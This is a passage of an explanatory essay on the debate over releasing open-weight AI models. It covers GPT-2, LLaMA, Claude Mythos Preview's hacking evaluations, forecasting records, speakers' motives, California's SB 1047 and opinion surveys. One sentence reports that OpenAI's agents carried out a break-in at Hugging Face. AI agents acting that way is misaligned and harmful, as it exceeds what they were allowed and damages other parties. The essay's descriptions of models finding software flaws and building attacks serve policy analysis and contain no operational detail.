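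No wave of attacks traceable to LLaMA followed, and in July 2023 Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. People who judged the warnings by whether such attacks occurred could conclude that the alarm had been exaggerated, but a few months was too short to settle the question because criminals were still learning to use these tools. AI-assisted fraud is now well documented, but it is rarely possible to tell which model a fraudster used.

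### Which warnings came true

The table sorts these warnings and adds one from 2026, about Anthropic's hacking model Claude Mythos Preview.

| Warning | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People will use open image models to make sexual images of real people and of children | Well-documented abuse | Borne out |
| Galactica will present falsehoods as science | The same flaw in ChatGPT and later chatbots | Borne out, mostly through other products |
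| People will use models like GPT-2 for mass-produced spam and deception | Homework cheating and junk articles first, then fraud with better models | Borne out in a different form |
| The LLaMA leak will cause a wave of scams and disinformation | No wave traced to LLaMA | Not borne out so far |
| People will use GPT-4chan to spread abuse on other sites | No documented campaign | Not borne out so far |
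| Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would endanger the world's software | Anthropic restricted it while defenders made repairs | Impossible to judge |

The warnings about biological weapons also belong among those not borne out so far.

The GPT-2 warning can be judged even though OpenAI delayed the full model. OpenAI released that model in November 2019, and no serious harm came of it. An earlier release would probably have been harmless too. Precautions made the warning about the millennium bug harder to judge. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year. When little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that there had never been much of a problem.

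The first harms to arrive were the ones that people arguing about release had paid the least attention to. People discussing GPT-2 had in mind an attack on a country. Fake sexual images hurt one person at a time and did not require a frontier model, while junk articles and homework cheating did not involve anyone trying to do harm.

Withholding model weights could have made fake sexual images harder to produce, but it would have done almost nothing about cheating, the other neglected harm. As Narayanan and Kapoor observed, a company can train a chatbot to refuse to write misinformation but can't stop students from asking it for essays.

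### GPT-2 as a precedent

People who distrust new warnings often cite GPT-2. Their simplest argument is that OpenAI called the model too dangerous to release, then released it, and nothing happened, so people should expect nothing to happen next time. LeCun similarly pointed to years without the predicted harm when he defended Galactica. Narayanan and Kapoor made a more careful version of the argument in 2023, writing that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use "for a while now".

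Carlini had been a sceptic before he changed his mind. In 2019 he represented Google at a dinner OpenAI held about GPT-2, and went to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He still thinks he was right about the model, which he says did "exactly zero damage to anyone", but he decided that he had been "right for the wrong reasons". GPT-2 was harmless because it was incompetent, which did not show that more capable models would be harmless too. The people who worried about what such tools might do later had the better argument.

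Carlini wrote this in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, so he was hardly neutral. He also wrote that a model able to find unknown flaws in the Linux kernel could obviously cause "mass havoc". Models began finding such flaws within about a year, but the havoc has been slower to appear, which shows that someone can be right about an ability and still misjudge its effects.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

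Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that roughly 50 organisations had access. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compared the decision with OpenAI's 2019 decision on GPT-2 and noted that some of the same people were involved, including Jack Clark, who had handled OpenAI's policy work on GPT-2.

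OpenAI's evidence had been samples of text and a list of possible misuses, whereas Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In tests on Firefox, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

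Opinions split at once. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman interrupted his coverage of a war to raise the alarm, and Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, questioned the panic. An expert quoted by Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and suspected Anthropic of planting seeds in "the hype garden". The programmer Simon Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous is a great way to build excitement, but wrote, "in this case I expect their caution is warranted". The podcast host Rob Wiblin had made an alarming video about the model. Accused of exaggerating, he put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50%, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

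On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, called this the GPT-2 routine all over again: "Scare, hype, release." He pointed out that the world had not ended and that a model supposedly too dangerous in April was on sale in June. (He also accused Anthropic of acting for money, which is a separate question from whether the model was dangerous.)

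His summary leaves out part of the sequence. In April, Anthropic said it would develop safeguards on a less risky model and then make Mythos-class models widely available. In June, it added safeguards to the public version and, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), offered the accompanying Mythos 5 only to vetted partners who already had access to the preview. The public release followed the plan announced in April, so it was not an admission that the original warning was false.

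### What outside reviewers found

The UK's AI Security Institute, which had access to Mythos Preview, reported its test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the 32-step attack on the institute's simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. As in the institute's tests of open-weight models, the network had no active defenders.

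In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find, including about fifteen benchmarks, and distinguished finding a flaw from building an attack that uses it. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 in building attacks, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

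Some sceptics had reported that the two models were about equal. Epoch AI attributed this partly to a mix-up in which some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Several older tests were also so easy for both models that they could not show a difference.

Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws disclosed in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, and curl's maintainers saw no evidence that it was much better than their earlier tools. The security startup AISLE reported that even some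 small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised.

Anthropic was therefore right about half of its claim, and the other half remains uncertain. Epoch AI concluded that the abilities were more than hype, and that if everyone had them, organisations would have to fix software much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. This is far more support than anyone found for the fear that GPT-2 was dangerous.

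The prediction of harm is harder to test. No serious attacks were publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 in the weeks after its release, which counts somewhat against the most alarming forecasts. But defenders had already spent four months repairing software with Mythos Preview when GLM-5.3 was released, so the absence of such attacks can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April.

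### How much a quiet record proves

Suppose a researcher warns of ten unrelated dangers, gives each a 5% chance, and is exactly right about all of them. The chance that none occurs is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

The most likely result of ten perfectly judged warnings is therefore no disasters at all, and critics will call it ten false alarms.

*Beyond the Binary* goes slightly too far in saying that the absence of catastrophe is no evidence of safety. It is weak evidence. Compare this researcher with a sceptic who gives each danger only a 0.5% chance. On the sceptic's figures, the chance that none of the ten dangers occurs is about 95%, compared with 60% on the researcher's. The record therefore favours the sceptic's view by a ratio of about 1.6. Someone who first thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the sceptic a 61% chance.

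A disaster would be much stronger evidence for the researcher's view than a quiet case is for the sceptic's. The researcher thought a disaster ten times as likely in each case as the sceptic did, so a single disaster would favour the researcher's view by ten to one. It would take about 50 quiet cases to cancel that out.

Real AI dangers also grow as models improve, unlike the ten in this example. In an essay read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), Scott Alexander illustrates this with a patient taking increasing doses of an experimental drug. A doctor warns that 100 mg may be unsafe, and the patient takes it without harm. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and is wrong both times. The patient stops listening, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

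Suppose, for illustration, that the lethal dose is equally likely to be anywhere up to 2,000 mg. The first dose then has a 5% chance of killing the patient. If the patient survives each dose, the chance that the next one is fatal is about 8% at 250 mg, 14% at 500 mg and 33% at 1,000 mg. The patient has a 75% chance of surviving the first three doses, but the doctor is still right to object more strongly each time, because each increase is larger than the last.

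The comparison holds only if a lethal dose exists, and people disagree about whether one does in the case of AI. It could also excuse someone who issues the same warning forever, since no number of years without a disaster would count against the person predicting it.

### What would discredit a warner

A bad forecasting record would have to include confident predictions that failed. If someone gave each of ten independent dangers a 50% chance of occurring within a year and none occurred, it would be sensible to stop trusting that person's numbers, because the chance of that happening if the estimates were right is about one in 1,000. But people can ask for a precaution without making such a prediction, as they do when they buy a smoke alarm.

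People can check claims about a model's abilities much sooner than predictions of harm. If Epoch AI and the AI Security Institute had found Mythos Preview no better than its predecessors at building attacks, Anthropic's next warning would deserve much less trust, whether or not anyone had been hacked. People who issue warnings should also learn from cases where no harm follows. After GPT-2 had been public for years, anyone who still said that a model no better than it was dangerous would be ignoring the evidence.

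By these standards, the GPT-2 warning does little to discredit OpenAI. The company gave no probability of disaster, said it was unsure of its decision, and correctly claimed that the model wrote unusually coherent text. But the warning was so vague that OpenAI shouldn't get much credit for predicting the fraud that came later.

People who dismiss warnings need the same scrutiny, because someone who always predicts that nothing will happen can have an excellent record while models are weak. Carlini's forecast for GPT-2 was correct, but anyone who kept making the same forecast for every open model would have been wrong by the time people were using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children.

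## How motives and framing affect which warnings are taken seriously

Few people in the open-release debate have a forecasting record long enough to check, because one takes years to build. It is quicker to ask what a speaker stands to gain. Critics accuse people who warn about open models of wanting publicity, wanting to be the only ones trusted with AI, or seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the established companies they should restrain. Others accuse defenders of open models of wanting to sell chips or undercut rivals. A commentary in The Wire Science asked why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that companies give up less by discussing a hypothetical threat than by fixing the harm AI already does.

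The American public was less suspicious, at least in 2023. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports a September 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 voters, in which 68% thought companies calling for strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public and 31% thought they were acting out of self-interest. AI Impacts describes the institute as a "pro-caution advocacy organization", so it has a motive of its own.

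### Huang and Amodei in 2025

In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang responded that Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone would lose their jobs. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and pointed out that he wanted a national transparency standard that would bind Anthropic too.

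Amodei answered more angrily on a podcast on 30 July, calling the idea that he wanted to control the whole industry "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). He also called open source a "red herring", because people can't read a model's weights the way they can read code. Nvidia responded by criticising "regulatory capture against open source".

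Both companies had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from limits on open ones. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Anthropic was lobbying for export controls that would restrict where Nvidia could sell its chips.

Huang also objected to companies that build AI "in a dark room" and then expect people to believe it is safe. This is a better objection than his guess about Amodei's beliefs, because it applies to a sincere company as much as to a cynical one. A company could partly address this objection by letting independent testers examine its models, without publishing the weights.

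### The quarrel of July 2026

The argument turned personal again a year later, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and American officials considered restricting Chinese models. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* quotes some of the exchanges. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on X that open-weight models were "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI progress. He predicted that the administration would create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, replied, "What a stupid thing to say."

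People can judge both of Ball's claims without knowing why he made them. His prediction was partly right, since the bills in Congress against government use of Chinese models are a risk for any business that builds on those models. His other claim depends on whether cheap open models take more money from frontier research than they save for everyone else. Where Ball works doesn't settle that question, and OpenAI's interests were not simple, because within days it signed the industry letter defending open weights, as Andreessen Horowitz did.

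David Sacks, who had already said that the closed laboratories wanted the government to get rid of their open competitors, also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. The company trains its models on other people's writing, sometimes against the authors' wishes, but objects when competitors train on its models' answers. That is a fair challenge to anyone who calls distillation theft, but it doesn't affect whether Kimi K3 can help someone break into a network.

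One accusation was much harder to check. According to PPC Land, an anonymous source told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies returned to the administration every few months to propose a ban on open-source models. Anthropic says it has never advocated such a ban. Both statements could be true, since the source didn't name the laboratories or allies. Outsiders weren't in those meetings and can't assess the motives of a source they can't identify.

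Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, gave the most even-handed account of the interests involved, though he chose not to discuss Google. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) argued that open models threaten the enormous valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia gains if many companies train and run models and none grows strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. Artzi also counted academics among the interested parties, because open models are "a lifeline" for them, and admitted that this applied to his own research.

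He thought these interests had kept people from discussing harder questions. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but someone has to pay for the expensive chips and electricity needed to train a large model. If Chinese laboratories rely on distillation, the closed companies are paying part of the development cost. If they rely on state subsidies, the supply of free models depends on Chinese industrial policy. Both possibilities affect how long open release can last, though neither shows that it is dangerous.

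### When a motive is evidence

A speaker's motive matters when the listener has to take the speaker's word. Suppose an outsider thinks a new model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If the model is dangerous, its developer will warn people 90% of the time. If the model is harmless and the developer gains nothing from a false alarm, the developer will still mistakenly warn people 10% of the time. After hearing a warning, the outsider should think the model is 90% likely to be dangerous.

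Now suppose the developer profits from looking powerful, and would issue a warning about a harmless model 60% of the time. The same warning should then raise the outsider's estimate from 50% to only

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

The profit motive removes most of the warning's value as evidence, but it does not make the warning a reason to think the model is safe. People sometimes imply that it does when they dismiss a warning as marketing.

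If an independent laboratory then tests the model with a method that is right 95% of the time, and confirms the danger, the estimates rise to about 99% for the disinterested developer and 97% for the self-interested one, so the motive now makes little difference.

With GLM-5.3, independent testers confirmed the jump in hacking ability that Anthropic had warned about. The blogger 1a3orn was right to give less weight to Anthropic's 2023 claims about biological risk, which outsiders couldn't check.

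A company can publish accurate test results and leave out the tests that went badly, so a reader who knows the company's interests can tell which missing results to ask for. Nvidia and Hugging Face could likewise be selective when they give examples of open models helping defenders. Statements that go against the speaker's own interests deserve extra weight. Z.AI's admission that GLM-5.3's cyber ability had grown faster than the company expected is more convincing than a boast about the model's safety would have been.

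Motives also matter when judging a company's promises, because nobody can test today whether it will withhold a dangerous model next year when a competitor is about to overtake it. Amodei made a similar point about why he left OpenAI, saying that safety work fails unless a company's leaders have sincere motivations. He was sensibly asking people to consider motives when they choose whom to work for, and he would presumably accept that they can question his too.

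Proposed laws are easier to judge than their supporters' motives, because anyone can read the text and work out who would gain. Amodei acknowledged that banning Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition. The ban would have that effect whether its supporters acted out of greed or fear.

### California's SB 1047

Framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue to present as central. The clearest example of two sides framing the same proposal in incompatible ways is SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024. Supporters presented it as a basic safety duty for the largest AI companies, while opponents presented it as a threat to innovation and open research.

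The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), initially covered only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Jeremy Howard's high estimate for copying GPT-2 had been $100,000, a thousandth of that. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, would also have counted as a developer. Developers had to do the following:

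- Before training, protect the model against theft, make sure they could shut it down, and publish a safety plan.
- Before release, test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent this.
- From 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.
- Report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, which is a form of marginal risk test. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state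 could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training ($10 million if that cost was $100 million), or 30% for a repeat violation.

The bill did not ban open weights. Its shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so a company that had published a model would not have had to shut down other people's copies. The duty of reasonable care also covered copies outside the developer's control, and the developer's safety plan had to cover what people might do by altering the model or removing its safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described developers as liable for models they "directly control", which fits the shutdown duty better than the duty of care.

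Each side therefore had a point. Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would turn promises the companies had already made into law, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The newsletter thezvi summed up most of the requirements as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". The requirements were harder for open developers than this summary suggests, because they could not police users after release and so had to be confident before publication that nobody could turn the model into something much worse.

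Opponents who said the bill threatened open research left out its $100 million threshold, which few if any university groups could have reached. The bill also reserved a seat for the open-source community on the nine-member board overseeing the rules, and barred board members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated. It proposed a public computing cluster for research, but only if the legislature later funded it. A small laboratory might still have suffered indirectly if the bill had led Meta to stop publishing large models, because the laboratory would have had fewer models to work with.

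Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. A simple theory of regulatory capture doesn't predict this split. Meta's opposition fits its interest in open models, but OpenAI and Google sold closed models and should have welcomed the bill if its main effect had been to cripple open competitors. They may have cared more about their own legal duties. Anthropic's support is consistent with both concern about safety and a wish to burden its rivals, so it doesn't show which motive mattered.

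Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of their risk. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give people "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and did not rule out a law that applied only in California.

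Newsom did not mention open models or open research in his veto message, though he did worry about curtailing innovation. Opponents' warnings about open research may have influenced him privately, but the message is not evidence that they did. A bill that met his main objection would also cover small, specialised models, which would worry open developers more because it would reach many more of the people who publish weights.

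Senator Wiener's office replied that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". It also complained that Newsom had criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

### From research ethics to national security

In 2019 the debate over GPT-2 was mostly about what a responsible researcher should publish. People also worried about foreign propaganda, but expected researchers to deal with it through norms, staged release and review. In 2020 the NeurIPS conference required authors to write about the possible impact of their work and rejected four papers on ethical grounds.

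In 2023, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* published an editorial against "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people assess risks in public, responds to that editorial.

The White House asked AI companies to secure their model weights in 2023, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that it would be irresponsible to publish the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, and that people should weigh the harms and benefits of each release.

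By July 2026 both sides argued mainly in terms of national security. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called Moonshot's alleged distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage" and said it had helped an adversary's military. Defenders of open weights put "American AI Leadership" in the title of their letter. Three days later Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 30 organisations to persuade lawmakers that open models were "defensive assets, not liabilities".

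Each way of framing the issue leaves something out:

| Frame | Main question | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Research ethics | What should researchers publish? | Governments and companies that ignore researchers' norms; people outside the field |
| Extinction | Could AI escape human control? | Present harms, such as fake sexual images |
| National security | Does a release help an adversary? | Harm to private individuals; abuse by one's own government; the needs of science |
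| Competition | Who profits from a restriction? | Whether the model is dangerous |

The national security frame has the most serious gap, because it focuses on attacks by foreign powers and leaves out the best-documented harm from open weights, which is fake sexual images, such as those teenagers make of their classmates. The frame also draws attention away from American laboratories, even though OpenAI's own agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. Ted Underwood, a professor at the University of Illinois, objected to Amodei's post on similar grounds, writing that the line between democracies and autocracies "is not as crisp as this pretends".

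In *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, Shao and Graylin (2026) framed the AI race as a contest between open and closed models instead of one between two countries. They wrote that the only reason to ban open models near the frontier "may be an anti-competitive one". That claim was too strong, because ten days later Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and delayed releasing its weights for safety checks, despite having strong commercial reasons to publish them. Shao and Graylin did accept that criminals might misuse open models, and argued that the United States and China should cooperate for that reason.

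### What AI researchers said when asked

The best evidence of what AI researchers in general thought about publishing models in 2019 is a survey by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The survey ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019, during OpenAI's staged release. They emailed 3,030 authors from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 524 answered at least some of the questions.

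They asked whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", meaning serious discussion of the ethical implications before publishing. Of the respondents, 59% agreed, though only 20% agreed strongly. Most (84%) thought researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time, but only 22% thought this about the trained model. On average, respondents thought researchers should be encouraged, but not required, to share code, data and models.

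The custom of publishing everything was therefore weaker than the reaction to GPT-2 suggested. A researcher could support review in general and still oppose withholding a model or think OpenAI had handled GPT-2 badly. The respondents also trusted OpenAI more than most of the other companies listed. These findings should be treated with some caution because 83% of the people contacted did not reply. Each respondent also rated only three of the seven parts of research, so at most about 225 people answered the question about trained models.

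Researchers in the survey rated the importance of risks from US-China competition at 1.8 out of 3, well below the other 12 issues listed. The American public had rated these risks 2.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some researchers may have taken the danger seriously but doubted that companies and governments could manage it.

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 51 experts from leading laboratories, universities and civil society. Of these, 98% agreed that laboratories trying to build human-level AI should assess a model's risks before deploying it. The group was small and carefully chosen, and people who agree on testing can still disagree about what to do with the results.

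*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites a 2025 poll that asked experts whether to ban future open-source models that people could use to make weapons of mass destruction. The experts were split, even though the danger was a premise of the question. Some may have doubted that a ban would work, or that anyone could reliably identify such a model.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, most were not chiefly worried about extinction. Tech Brew (2025) reports that the team thought researchers' range of views was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". No newer survey seems to have repeated the 2019 question about sharing trained models, so nobody knows whether researchers have become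 more or less willing to see models withheld.

### What the public says, and how pollsters ask

Few polls have asked Americans directly about open release. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models, 23% supported it, and 30% did neither. The institute said it avoided the word "weights" because most people wouldn't know it. That is understandable, but respondents may have taken "open sourcing" to mean publishing readable code, and the word "powerful" may have made them think of danger.

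In June 2024 the institute asked 1,040 Americans to choose between "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" and a careful approach that would prevent the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use, TIME reported. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. The result is hard to interpret because the question mentioned terrorists but none of the benefits of release. If it had mentioned hospitals that want to keep patients' records on their own computers, support for the careful approach might have been lower.

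The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters gives a better idea of how much the choice of question matters, though its published findings don't cover open weights. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. Support was highest for mandatory standards when the only alternative was no regulation, and lowest for national-security testing, although that question mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. More Republicans than Democrats supported security testing (65% to 56%), while Democrats were somewhat more supportive of government-led safety standards. The questions described different policies, so wording can't account for all of the variation.

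Support for banning local data centres in the poll depended on the alternative offered. The ban won 57% support when the alternative was allowing data centres with no AI rules, but 38% when the alternative was allowing them with safety rules. A poll on open weights might find a similar drop in support for a ban if it offered release after independent testing, instead of only a ban or no rules.

Mentioning China also seems to change people's answers. America's New Majority Project asked Americans the same question before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. The share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%. The poll appears to have had no comparison group, so some of the change could come from people guessing what the pollster wanted. In June 2026, before Kimi K3 came out, Pew Research Center (2026)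 found that 36% of Americans already thought China was more advanced in AI than the United States, while 12% thought the United States was ahead.

No published experiment seems to have tested how framing affects opinions about open weights, so claims that one side is winning because of its framing are guesses. Researchers could test this by describing the same release to everyone while randomly varying whether the description emphasizes scientific freedom, competition or national security. They could also vary who gives the warning (a competitor or an independent laboratory) and whether other testers have confirmed it, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions. Detecting a rise in support from 50% to 60% between any two versions would take nearly 400 people in each, or about 4,700 in total. The researchers would learn whether people discount warnings from interested speakers sensibly, by caring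 less about motives once others have checked the claim.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The closest experiments concern AI risk in general. Critics often argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons.

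Participants were randomly assigned to read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms, such as bias, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

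The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which every group considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would expect. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

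This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a participant can rate both kinds of danger highly, but a legislative committee that spends its year on bioweapons has less time for fake sexual images. Critics who worry about how journalists, funders and lawmakers divide their attention would need evidence about those groups.

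People can also take a warning seriously without doing anything about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see how the danger relates to their own lives. They report that people respond more to personal harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they know the problem well but have a stake in the answer.

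If they are right, people who want to restrict dangerous open-weight models have a problem. Closed models can replace workers and damage relationships just as easily as open ones, so a campaign about those harms would give voters little reason to care whether a developer publishes the weights. Fake sexual images are an exception, because they affect people personally and open weights make them harder to prevent.
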